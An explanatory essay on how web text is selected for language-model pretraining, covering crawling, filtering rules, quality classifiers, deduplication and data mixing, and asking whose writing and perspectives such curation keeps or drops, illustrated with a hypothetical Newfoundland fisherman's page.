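# Who chooses "high-quality" text for AI training, and whose perspectives are left out

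## What is training-data curation, and what would make it a crisis?

Training-data curation is the selection and preparation of the text from which a language model learns. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, before any training as an assistant. Most of that text comes from the public web. Software discards most of the web text that developers collect, using rules and examples that people picked. Some critics call this a "curation crisis," though that is not an established technical term.

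A curator is any person or organisation that decides which text enters the corpus. GenLaw, a group of researchers on generative AI and law, points out that curators first choose whole sources, then use automatic filters to choose documents within them. The group also objects to the phrase "clean data". Curators want data that produces a good model, but "good" can mean many things because people use the same model to answer factual questions, tell stories and get advice. Testing every choice would cost too much, so curators make many with little validation.

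FineWeb, an English corpus from the company Hugging Face, shows how much text curation can remove. The company built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Basic filters left about 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates cut that to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. A stricter subset, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational, less than a tenth of FineWeb. Hugging Face also offers a version of this subset with 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many, which differs only in using a lower cutoff for the same classifier's ratings.

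### From a web page to a model

Suppose a retired fisherman in Newfoundland writes a web page, in the local English, about how to tell sound sea ice from rotten ice. Before a model can learn from the page, a crawler (a program that visits web addresses and saves the pages) has to find it. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Each crawl is a sample of the web and may not include the fisherman's page. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but this takes a lot of money and expertise, and many corpora start from Common Crawl.

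Extraction software then strips menus, advertisements and footers from the saved page, which decides what counts as the page's content. Penedo and colleagues trained one small model on text they had extracted themselves and another on the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. The model trained on their own extraction was clearly better.

Curators use language-identification software, which labels the language of a document, to decide whether a page is English enough for an English corpus. Penedo and colleagues set the cutoff at a score of 0.65. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5 for a corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan. No fact about English determines which cutoff is right, and some text is hard to classify, such as GenLaw's example of an English sentence full of Italian place names.

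Curators next apply rules that count words, symbols and repeated lines. These rules are meant to catch gibberish and spam, but they also define what a normal page looks like. C4, a corpus that Google researchers released in 2019, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, a rule that would delete any list of ice types the fisherman wrote. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule removes around 30% of all tokens, and they replaced it with a milder version that removes about 10%. Li and colleagues compared an older set of rules with a relaxed one on the same 39.1 billion documents. The older rules kept 12.7 billion and the relaxed rules kept 34.2 billion. They relaxed the rules mainly to save formulas and technical writing, and they exempted pages on mathematics, science and code altogether, an exemption that probably would not cover a fisherman's page of practical advice.

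Removing duplicates determines how often a text appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for each step in preparing the data for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research nonprofit. The process began with 252.6 billion web documents. Address lists, counting rules and language identification left 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. This drop overstates how much distinct writing the developers discarded, because crawlers save the same pages repeatedly. Li and colleagues, who removed exact copies early, found 41.4 billion distinct documents among 184.9 billion.

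Even removing duplicates can unintentionally make a dataset worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In the snapshot they checked, the remaining tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately produced better models, so they kept that method.

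A harm filter removes toxic, hateful or sexual text before pretraining. Developers often run part of it early, as a list of banned addresses. It can also be a blocklist, a list of words whose presence causes a page to be dropped, or a trained model; the developers in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) use a model to find text that their policies prohibit. Here the curator decides which subjects and words are unacceptable, and a fisherman who swears may lose the page. (A guardrail is something else: a model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content once an AI system is in use.)

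The page now goes through a quality filter, a rule or model that scores documents and either keeps those above a cutoff or samples them by score. Many filters learn from a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, that the curator assumes is good. The FineWeb-Edu filter learned from 460,000 pages that a language model had rated for educational value. Developers filter this strictly because it improves results on the tests they use. Penedo and colleagues trained small models of equal size on equal amounts of text, and using the educational subset raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%.

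Documents that pass the filters don't all count equally, because developers also decide how much of each source and topic to include in training, a step called mixing. Web pages make up 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, academic PDFs 14%, code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks 0.04%. Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of benchmarks. The resulting mix gave far more weight to science and software than the web does. They then sampled documents by quality within each topic. In their example, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

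After the main pretraining run, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, more than half of them synthetic (machine-generated). It then went through post-training, which uses instructions, preferences and reasoning problems to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The fisherman's page is not used directly in this stage. But post-training affects which of the things a model has learned appear in its answers, and in what style, so a gap in the answers is not the same as a gap in the corpus.

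### Never online, never crawled, filtered out

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, made an influential early case against assuming that a corpus the size of the web must represent the people of the world. It argued that internet access, the paths crawlers follow and the filters developers apply each narrow the range of voices. At each stage, it argued, the people most likely to remain are those who hold the "hegemonic" view, that of a society's dominant groups.

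Some text was never online. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more often live in rich countries, and harassment drives some people off the large sites. Much knowledge exists only in speech, which is why Bender and colleagues pointed to oral history as a model for collecting data. If the fisherman had told only a grandchild about ice, changing a filter would not bring that knowledge into the training data.

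Other text is online, but the crawler never saves it. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people in the United States and Britain who blog about age discrimination. A crawler is less likely to find their blogs than blogs with more links to and from them. The Mozilla Foundation, which studied Common Crawl, notes that the archive's coverage leans strongly towards English. It also notes that Facebook and the *New York Times* block the archive from most or all of their pages. A newspaper that does this has chosen to be left out, so it would be odd to describe it as silenced.

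Curators also remove text they have already collected. Bender and colleagues discuss the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The filter reportedly did well at removing unintelligible documents, but what else it removed was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". They also predicted that the C4 blocklist, about 400 mostly sexual words, would reduce the amount of writing from LGBTQ communities, which they inferred from the words on the list. They had surveys on internet use and ethnographic research on harassment, so their 2021 case was weakest on filtering, the stage that curators control most.

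*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues for more curation, so people who quote it against curation misread it. It criticises "uncurated" data and asks developers to spend more on choosing and documenting text, and to collect no more than they can document. Developers have followed at most half of this advice. Some teams, such as those behind FineWeb and Olmo 3, now publish their recipes in detail, which lets others measure what a filter removes, but many companies still treat theirs as trade secrets. Training sets have also grown. The largest training-set size the 2021 paper lists is 745 gigabytes, and the Olmo 3 web pool is about 49 times that even after duplicates are removed. A newer paper in the same line of work, *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), adds that curators now have to detect and remove machine-written text, and predicts that automatic detectors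 could also remove the writing of marginalised groups.

### What "perspective" can mean

People who say a corpus leaves out perspectives may mean that it lacks a language, a dialect, authors of a certain social position, or an opinion or body of knowledge. The languages most at risk are low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few language tools, though some have many millions of speakers. Dialect is separate from language because a corpus can hold trillions of words of English but very little African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Social position includes an author's age, sex, class and country. A body of knowledge, such as how ice rots, doesn't depend on who writes it down or which variety of English they use.

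A corpus can gain any of these without the others. If a developer translates American encyclopedia articles into Yoruba, the corpus gains a language but no Nigerian knowledge. A professor in Lagos who writes in the English of academic journals adds a social position and perhaps some knowledge, but no dialect. Similarly, a model that does well on translated test questions may only have learned Western material in more languages. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) discusses Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU test, whose makers found that 28% of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge.

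*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) hypothesizes that more text improves a model only as long as it also adds more varieties of language. If that is right, developers who filter out dialects are making their own models worse.

A representation gap is the difference between a group's share of a corpus and its share of a comparison population, so anyone who says a group is missing has to name that population. It is also easy to measure the wrong group. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI used Reddit links to choose the training text for its GPT-2 model, so these figures describe the people whose votes helped select the pages, not the people who wrote them.

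### The charge, in four claims

"Crisis" is a strong word for a process that every developer needs in some form. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, a critical report on generative AI, counts poor data curation among the structural barriers to responsible models, and a charge of that kind combines several claims that call for different evidence:

1. Few people choose the text, and they are unrepresentative of those who write and use it.
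2. Their criteria reward polished prose.
3. Identifiable groups lose text as a result.
4. Models are narrower for it.

None of these four claims implies the next. A handful of curators might choose broadly. A filter might favour polished writing but remove a similar share of each group's text. A model might still learn what it needs from a group's writing after half of it is removed. It seems fair to speak of a crisis only if all four claims hold, the effects are large, and the people affected have no easy way to correct them.

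Reusing filtered datasets matters as much as the number of people who do the filtering, because it carries their preferences into new models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small, fully documented model whose English web text came from FineWeb-Edu and a similar corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with the filters that the makers of those datasets had already applied. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers' values enter a model through the way they define a quality filter, while many people don't know that their writing is in the corpus. Software may soon make some of the choices too. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) lists reduced human oversight of training data as a risk of using AI agents for this work, though it also expects the agents' logs to make decisions easier to audit.

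Published criteria for text quality cover both polish and substance. The scoring models in *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for example, rate grammar, coherence, factual accuracy, density of information and depth. A list of criteria alone cannot show which ones most affect the score of a knowledgeable but badly written page.

Some complaints about narrowness come from inside the industry. Li and colleagues at Meituan say that filters built on a single quality score reduce diversity and push out rare knowledge. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, which presents an IBM corpus, object that recent strict filters remove around 90% of the data. Both groups are mostly concerned about losing technical knowledge and running short of text. Neither argument is about dialects or communities, so these papers are not evidence for the third claim.

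The fourth claim may be the hardest to test. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* notes that an evaluation can find a model failing on some culture without showing where in the pipeline the failure began. If a model knew nothing about sea ice off Newfoundland, the cause might be a filter, a crawler that missed the relevant pages, the data mix, post-training, or a lack of written sources. To show that a filter was the cause, someone would have to train models that differ only in that filter and compare them.

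## Who decides what counts as high-quality text?

Testing the claim that few people choose the text, and that they differ from those who write and use it, requires a list of the choosers. That list includes many people and organizations that never set out to pick training data. A Reddit user who upvoted a link in 2016 may have helped choose the training text for GPT-2, and a newspaper that blocks crawlers affects what later models can learn. Researchers have surveyed some of these groups, but none of the surveys and audits described here covers the staff who prepare data inside the leading AI companies.

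### Common Crawl and the sites it visits

Gil Elbaz, who had co-founded an advertising-technology company that Google bought, started Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large search companies had. According to the tax filings examined in Card's *Financing Common Crawl*, Elbaz's foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, Microsoft gave $155,000, and nobody else gave anything. Common Crawl had one employee for a long time, and three when Baack studied it for Mozilla in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Yet at least 30 of the 47 text-generating models in Baack's sample, released between 2019 and October 2023, were trained on filtered versions of its archive. Common Crawl now has about 18 staff. Elbaz is its chairman, and his family's foundation is its main funder. Common Crawl lists its team's names and roles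 but gives no demographic figures.

Common Crawl's staff use a formula, harmonic centrality, instead of picking pages by hand. It scores a site by how few links separate it from all the others. For a site x, the score is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Unlike Google's PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't give more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the organisation preferred it because it resists spam better.

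The score influences whether Common Crawl visits a site and how many pages it takes. If the only link to the Newfoundland fisherman's page comes from a village museum's site that few other sites link to, the page starts with a low score. Common Crawl can still fetch it, because it adds points for pages it has never fetched or has not fetched recently.

Common Crawl also decides when to stop each crawl. In August 2023 its database held about 25 billion addresses, and each crawl fetched three to five billion of them. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Staff intervened by hand only against spam. The engineer wanted to cover more languages and regions, and said this would be the first thing to fix with more time and money. Crawls do include some new material. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026)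 lists 2.20 billion pages, about 35% of them from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from inside Common Crawl, Ostendorff (2026) tested how well the ranking serves people who train models. Ostendorff scored three million pages from 532,628 sites with ten classifiers that developers use to select text, then simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. Visiting the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting sites in random order, depending on the classifier. A perfect ordering would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. The central-first crawl also reached only 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for the random one.

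So the ranking seems to reduce variety without adding much of what developers call quality. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because Common Crawl built its archive as a general sample of the web. The simulation reordered pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and a live crawl under other rules might produce different results.

Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them with a classifier, and then crawling the best-scoring sites in depth. In simulation, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling every site to the same depth. But the classifier would also affect which pages are archived. At present, if one curator's filter rejects the fisherman's page, another curator can still find it in Common Crawl, but under the proposal the crawler might never save it. Ostendorff warns that languages, regions and kinds of content that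 classifiers score badly could become less well represented, and suggests reserving part of the crawl for broader exploration.

Common Crawl says it aims for wider coverage. In *Q2 2026 Update*, its executive director, Skrenta (2026), wrote that the dataset should represent the languages, communities and cultures of the open web. Since December 2024, the organisation has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses. Its success is hard to judge because nobody knows what the whole web contains, and the engineer told Baack that they understand the web less every year.

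### Site owners who refuse

A site owner can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Common Crawl does. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 sites for *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and found that restrictions aimed at AI were rising.

News sites rated reliable are more likely to refuse AI crawlers than sites rated as sources of misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) started from 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable and 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 9.1% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 60.0% of the reliable sites, up from 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reliable sites barred Common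 Crawl's crawler by name.

These publishers are removing text that most quality filters would probably rate highly, so curators are not responsible for every loss from a corpus. It is less clear how much these removals harm models. A new robots.txt rule does not delete pages that a crawler saved years ago, and Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that obeying publishers' refusals to be crawled made almost no difference to the general knowledge a model acquired.

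### Wikipedia editors, Reddit voters and journalists

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, but curators also use it as a reference corpus, so its editors help set the standard for billions of other pages. It makes up a larger share of public post-training data. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited post-training datasets containing 2.1 trillion tokens of text, over a trillion of which came from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia.

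Wikipedia's editors are largely volunteers, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Price (2011), in *Now Available*, summarised a survey of more than 5,000 editors in 22 languages, which found that 90% were male, 9% were female, and 61% had at least an undergraduate degree. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), citing the latest survey at the time, puts women at 14% of editors worldwide. If the two surveys are comparable, the share of women rose by five percentage points in more than a decade. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, sent out its 2026 survey on 16 April.

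In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) review research on the sources that curators most often assume to be good. A fairly small number of people write most of Wikipedia's content, and few editors come from rural areas. Of the ten people mentioned most on English Wikipedia, seven are American presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. The editors' backgrounds may explain some of this, but an encyclopedia also depends on whom historians and newspapers have already written about.

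OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, which made those users curators of its training data. Gururangan and colleagues report that in 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. The survey that Bender and colleagues cite gave similar figures. The 2016 figures date from only about three years before OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but they cover everyone on the site, and the people who voted on links may have differed from users overall.

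The voters, who were mostly young and male, largely picked the work of professional journalists, from a fairly narrow range of sites. The original GPT-2 corpus is unavailable, so Gururangan and colleagues analysed OpenWebText, an open copy that other researchers made with the same method. About 3,100 of its 311,000 domains (1%) supplied 75% of the documents, and ten sites, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*, supplied more than a tenth.

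Journalists are a narrow group in other ways. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that racial minorities were 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. They add that American reporters earned a median of $35,950 in 2020, which may keep out people who can't afford to start on low pay. A 2020 study of American book publishing, another source of reference text, found that 5% of the workforce was Black. These American figures apply only loosely to OpenWebText, because at least four of its ten largest sites are British or Canadian.

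Reddit continued to influence training data after GPT-2. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used pages that Reddit users had upvoted as the reference corpus when it filtered Common Crawl. Its filtered version was one of the two most popular in Baack's sample, and many developers who reused it did not discuss how EleutherAI had filtered it.

### Researchers, their models and paid annotators

Researchers usually choose the reference corpus and the cutoff. Their papers list their names and employers, so audits of dataset makers mostly count institutions by country.

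*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare et al., 2026) collected 13,462 records of new datasets from computational linguistics papers. Where a paper stated which countries its data represented, the study linked each of them to the countries where the dataset's makers worked. Makers in the United States accounted for 21.3% of these links, and makers in ten countries together accounted for 61%. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most datasets about the country were made without any institution there. Chinese institutions helped make 75% of the datasets about China, but Nigerian institutions helped make 22% of those about Nigeria, and Egyptian institutions 11% of those about Egypt.

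The concentration is greater when measured by text instead of papers. Longpre, Singh and colleagues traced 3,717 public text datasets to the headquarters of the organisations that made them. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of the tokens, and African and South American ones for less than 0.2%. The makers of text datasets score 0.92 on the Gini index, where 0 means an even spread among countries and 1 means total concentration. The number of countries represented has grown since 2013, but the index has not changed significantly.

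These audits are an imperfect guide to who chooses pretraining text. Nwatu and colleagues mostly counted datasets for research tasks such as translation, and Longpre, Singh and colleagues counted text for post-training. Both recorded where institutions were, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American. Neither covers the staff who select pretraining text inside companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues note that private datasets might fill some of the gaps they found in public ones. Baack found that OpenAI and Meta had released no information about the pretraining data for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Outsiders don't know what text was chosen for models like these, so they can't check the claim that the choosers are unrepresentative.

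Researchers now leave some of the grading to language models, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb-Edu. The people who write the grading instructions and the company that trained the grading model then both help decide what counts as high quality. A few companies may have a lot of influence. Longpre, Singh and colleagues found that four of the five models developers used most to write synthetic post-training data, a related task, came from OpenAI.

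Harm filters depend on another group, the annotators who label example texts as toxic or acceptable. The sources reviewed here contain little information about who labelled the data for any particular pretraining filter. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Crawford describes low-paid workers in Kenya, China and Colombia, but they cleaned up the toxic results of AI systems after training.

### Would other people choose differently?

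The demographics of the people who choose training text affect the corpus only if people from other backgrounds would choose differently. The most direct evidence on this comes from labels that mark text as harmful, because researchers can show the same post to many people and compare their answers.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied how people's beliefs relate to what they rate as toxic. In one study, about 640 people rated the same 15 posts, and in another, about 170 people rated nearly 600 posts. The posts included anti-Black statements, African American Language, and swearing. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American Language as toxic. A harm filter trained only on these participants' labels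 would tend to keep racist text and remove text in African American Language.

In *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and colleagues compared existing labels with the views of a much more international group. They collected 16,299 judgements from 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries on 600 items from datasets on hate speech and socially acceptable behaviour. The original labels, and the predictions of several models, agreed most with people who were Western, white, young and college-educated. Agreement was lowest for non-binary people and for people whose first language was not English.

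Both studies found associations, and neither built a filter or a corpus. Developers usually combine several people's labels and set a cutoff, which could shrink the differences between annotators or preserve them. *Annotators with Attitudes* concerns beliefs as well as identity, so a developer who recruited annotators by race or gender alone might still get a group with similar attitudes.

There is less evidence for the other choosers. Washington writes that training data reflect the perspective of the cultures where people design the models, and quotes an anonymous expert: "Large training data represents who is in power." The study Washington cites there found that tourists and other outsiders had taken most of the location-tagged photographs in a collection. This finding concerns who produces the material, so it doesn't show that different curators would have kept different pictures. To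 show that for text, researchers would want to compare corpora that different teams had built from the same web pages, but none of the work described here does so.

### People or targets

The rival explanation is that curators' backgrounds hardly matter because curators read almost none of the text. Crawford calculates that looking at each of the five billion images in LAION-5B for ten seconds would take 1,584 years. At that rate, the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after removing duplicates would take about 3,100 years. So curators write rules, train small models on the results, and keep whatever raises benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues even chose their mix of topics this way. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and notes that this is only a proxy for benchmark performance. If curators make each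 choice by score, their own tastes have little influence, and a team in Lagos might build the same corpus as a team in Seattle.

Practical pressures can also make teams' choices more alike. Baack found in EleutherAI's documentation that the group moved its cutoff to "filter our subset of CC to the size we needed". BigScience, a large international project that ran from 2021 to 2022, aimed to build an open alternative to the leading companies' models, but its members still added a filtered version of Common Crawl because leaving it out could have spoiled comparisons with earlier models. Meituan relaxed its rules mainly to save formulas and technical writing, a reason that would apply equally to an American laboratory.

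Benchmarks may leave more room for choice than this argument suggests. Ostendorff compared several companies' and researchers' filters for finding useful pretraining text and found that they disagreed about which sites were good. Site by site, the scores from two Nvidia filters had a correlation of about 0.53 with the share of pages that IBM's GneissWeb filter kept, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. For the filter behind DCLM-Baseline, the correlation was −0.06. Some of this disagreement is misleading because the DCLM filter was built for English and gives strangely high scores to sites in other languages, which an English pipeline would already have removed. Even so, the moderate correlation for Nvidia's filters means that developers with similar aims would keep somewhat different pages.

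People also choose the benchmarks. A test of school science favours pages that resemble textbooks, and a test on fishing, farming or caring for the elderly would probably favour others. The dataset records that Nwatu and colleagues collected include benchmarks, so some of the geographical concentration they found probably extends to the targets used for filtering. A more diverse team might therefore change a corpus more by choosing what to test than by adjusting the filter. On current evidence, identity and belief matter most where people judge text directly, as with harm labels. For quality filters, the target seems the better explanation, though none of the studies described here tested the two against each other.

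An experiment could separate the effect of who builds a corpus from the effect of the test they build it for. Suppose researchers recruited 40 small teams, half from the kinds of institution that build corpora now and half from communities that rarely take part. Every team would get the same crawled pages, tools and computing budget, and would produce a corpus of the same size. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign some teams to raise scores on the usual benchmarks and the rest to raise scores on a new test of practical and local knowledge. They would then measure how many documents the corpora shared and how much of each group's writing they kept, and train identical small models on the corpora.

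Teams working towards the same test should build similar corpora if targets decide the outcome, while the two kinds of team should build different ones if backgrounds matter. Each condition would need several teams, because any two teams will differ somewhat by chance. The researchers should also let some teams in each half choose their own target. A team of Newfoundland fishermen might build much the same corpus as a team of engineers when told to raise a science score, but a very different one when asked what a model ought to know.

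## How does a quality filter turn a preference into a score?

To choose among billions of pages, a curator needs a calculation that software can run on each one. Some filters count words and lines. Others measure how closely a page resembles a reference corpus such as Wikipedia, or learn from sample pages to grade as a large language model did. Each design has a particular step where someone's idea of good text enters, even when the designers tried to stay neutral.

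### Counting words and lines

DeepMind's rules for filtering web pages for its Gopher model are simple enough to apply by hand. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words. The words must average 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of the words must contain a letter. The filter removes a page if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, if more than 30% end in an ellipsis, or if it has more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. The page must also contain at least two of eight common words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

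Other rules limit repetition, because repeated text is often uninformative and language models of the time tended to repeat themselves. A page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent pair of words takes up more than 20% of its characters. Suppose the Newfoundland fisherman also posts a ballad with five four-line verses and the same four-line chorus after each. Sixteen of its 40 lines (40%) repeat an earlier line, so the filter removes the song.

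DeepMind preferred rules partly because it worried that a classifier trained on a "gold" set, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, could "inadvertently erase certain dialects, sociolects and writing styles". Its required-word rule probably does little harm to dialects, since almost any page in Newfoundland English would contain two of the eight words. The rules select for format instead, favouring continuous prose at least a paragraph long, with few lists and no refrains. DeepMind checked the rules by training models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measuring how well they predicted other text, including book passages and a collection of summaries. These tests were very unlikely to show whether the rules removed too many songs.

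Penedo and colleagues applied Gopher's rules to FineWeb with the original limits, then used statistics to look for new rules. They measured more than 50 properties of the pages in two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which they regarded as better because of their earlier experiments with duplicates. When a property was more common in the other version, they set a tentative cutoff for it. They ended up with 16 candidate rules and kept the three that most improved small test models. One of the three removes any page where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Many poems would fail that rule, although nobody at Hugging Face decided to exclude poetry.

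Filter rules written for English must be adapted for other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb method to many languages, still requires a text to contain two common words, but it draws up a new list for each language from word frequencies in reference text. Each list includes every word above a minimum frequency rather than a fixed number of words, because German, for example, uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses "the". In some languages the reference text, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the words identified as common were English.

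Different sets of rules can also produce very different results on the same pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) tested two sets on Portuguese web pages. Gopher's rules removed about 20% of the documents, and a selection of C4's rules removed about 43%, so at least a fifth of the pages passed one set of rules and failed the other.

### Measuring resemblance to Wikipedia

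Counting rules only pass or fail a page. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, a project at Facebook, gave each page a score by training a small language model on Wikipedia and measuring how much each page surprised it. The measure is perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity on that text is 50, and at 1 in 500 it is 500. A lower perplexity means the text more closely resembles Wikipedia.

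The CCNet model is fast because it predicts each token from only the four before it. For the same reason, a low perplexity mostly means that a page's short phrases are common in Wikipedia. The calculation doesn't measure whether the page is true or useful.

Wenzek and colleagues trained such models for 48 languages and split the pages in each language into equal thirds, which they called head, middle and tail. They set the boundaries separately for each language because the models were hard to compare. The English model, for example, was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one. With this method, a third of the pages in every language are put in the tail, however good they are.

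News and well-written text mostly ended up in the head. Lists of keywords scored badly, as the designers wanted, but so did some valid writing, including blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. The fisherman's page, which is conversational and full of terms for ice, would probably score badly too. Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete any text because of its score, since some of the tail might be useful. But Penedo and colleagues report that CC-100, a multilingual corpus made with the CCNet software, includes only text with low perplexity.

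Some evidence supports the ranking. Wenzek and colleagues learned numerical representations of English words from each third and tested them on analogies. The head scored 77.9, the middle 74.2 and the tail 62.0. But the tail mixes keyword spam with speech-like writing, so we can't tell from the test which of them lowered the score. DeepMind's researchers raised the separate concern that this kind of ranking can give worthless, repetitive text a good score because it is easy to predict.

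### Separating reference text from random pages

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter on two sets of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes the first as curated text such as Wikipedia, books and WebText, the collection of Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. The second was unfiltered Common Crawl. Nobody had to label pages individually, because every page in the first set counted as a positive example and every page in the second as a negative one, regardless of how good it was.

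The classifier used logistic regression, which adds up evidence from individual words:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here, s is the page's score, between 0 and 1. Each x counts how often the page uses a word (or a small group of words that share a slot in memory), each w is a weight the classifier has learned, and b is a constant. A word that is more common in the reference pile than in random web pages tends to get a positive weight. "Slob" is a Newfoundland word for slushy sea ice. If it is more common in the random pages, each use will probably lower the score of the fisherman's page, however accurate the page is.

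Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish between text from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books (80 million words each) and text from Common Crawl (240 million words). It classified new text correctly 91.7% of the time. That is good evidence that the two groups contain different words, but it does not establish that one is better.

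OpenAI then used the score to sample pages instead of setting a fixed cutoff. Its software drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s, where s is the page's score. The appendix of the GPT-3 paper gives the line of code and the exponent, α = 9.

The chance of keeping a page depends on which version of the Pareto distribution the code uses. In the classical version the smallest possible draw is 1. Since 1 − s is never more than 1, that version would have kept practically everything. But OpenAI used the NumPy software library, and NumPy's documentation explains that its function draws from a shifted version that starts at 0. With that version, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−9. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives:

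chance of keeping a page = (2 − s)^−9

| Classifier's score (s) | Calculation | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0^−9 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.1^−9 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.2^−9 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 1.4^−9 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.5^−9 | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 2.0^−9 | 0.2% |

Small differences in score make a large difference to the chance that a page is kept. A page scoring 0.9 is about 16 times as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.5, and around 0.9, each extra 0.01 multiplies the chance by about 1.08. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unusual ones, so even a page scoring 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept.

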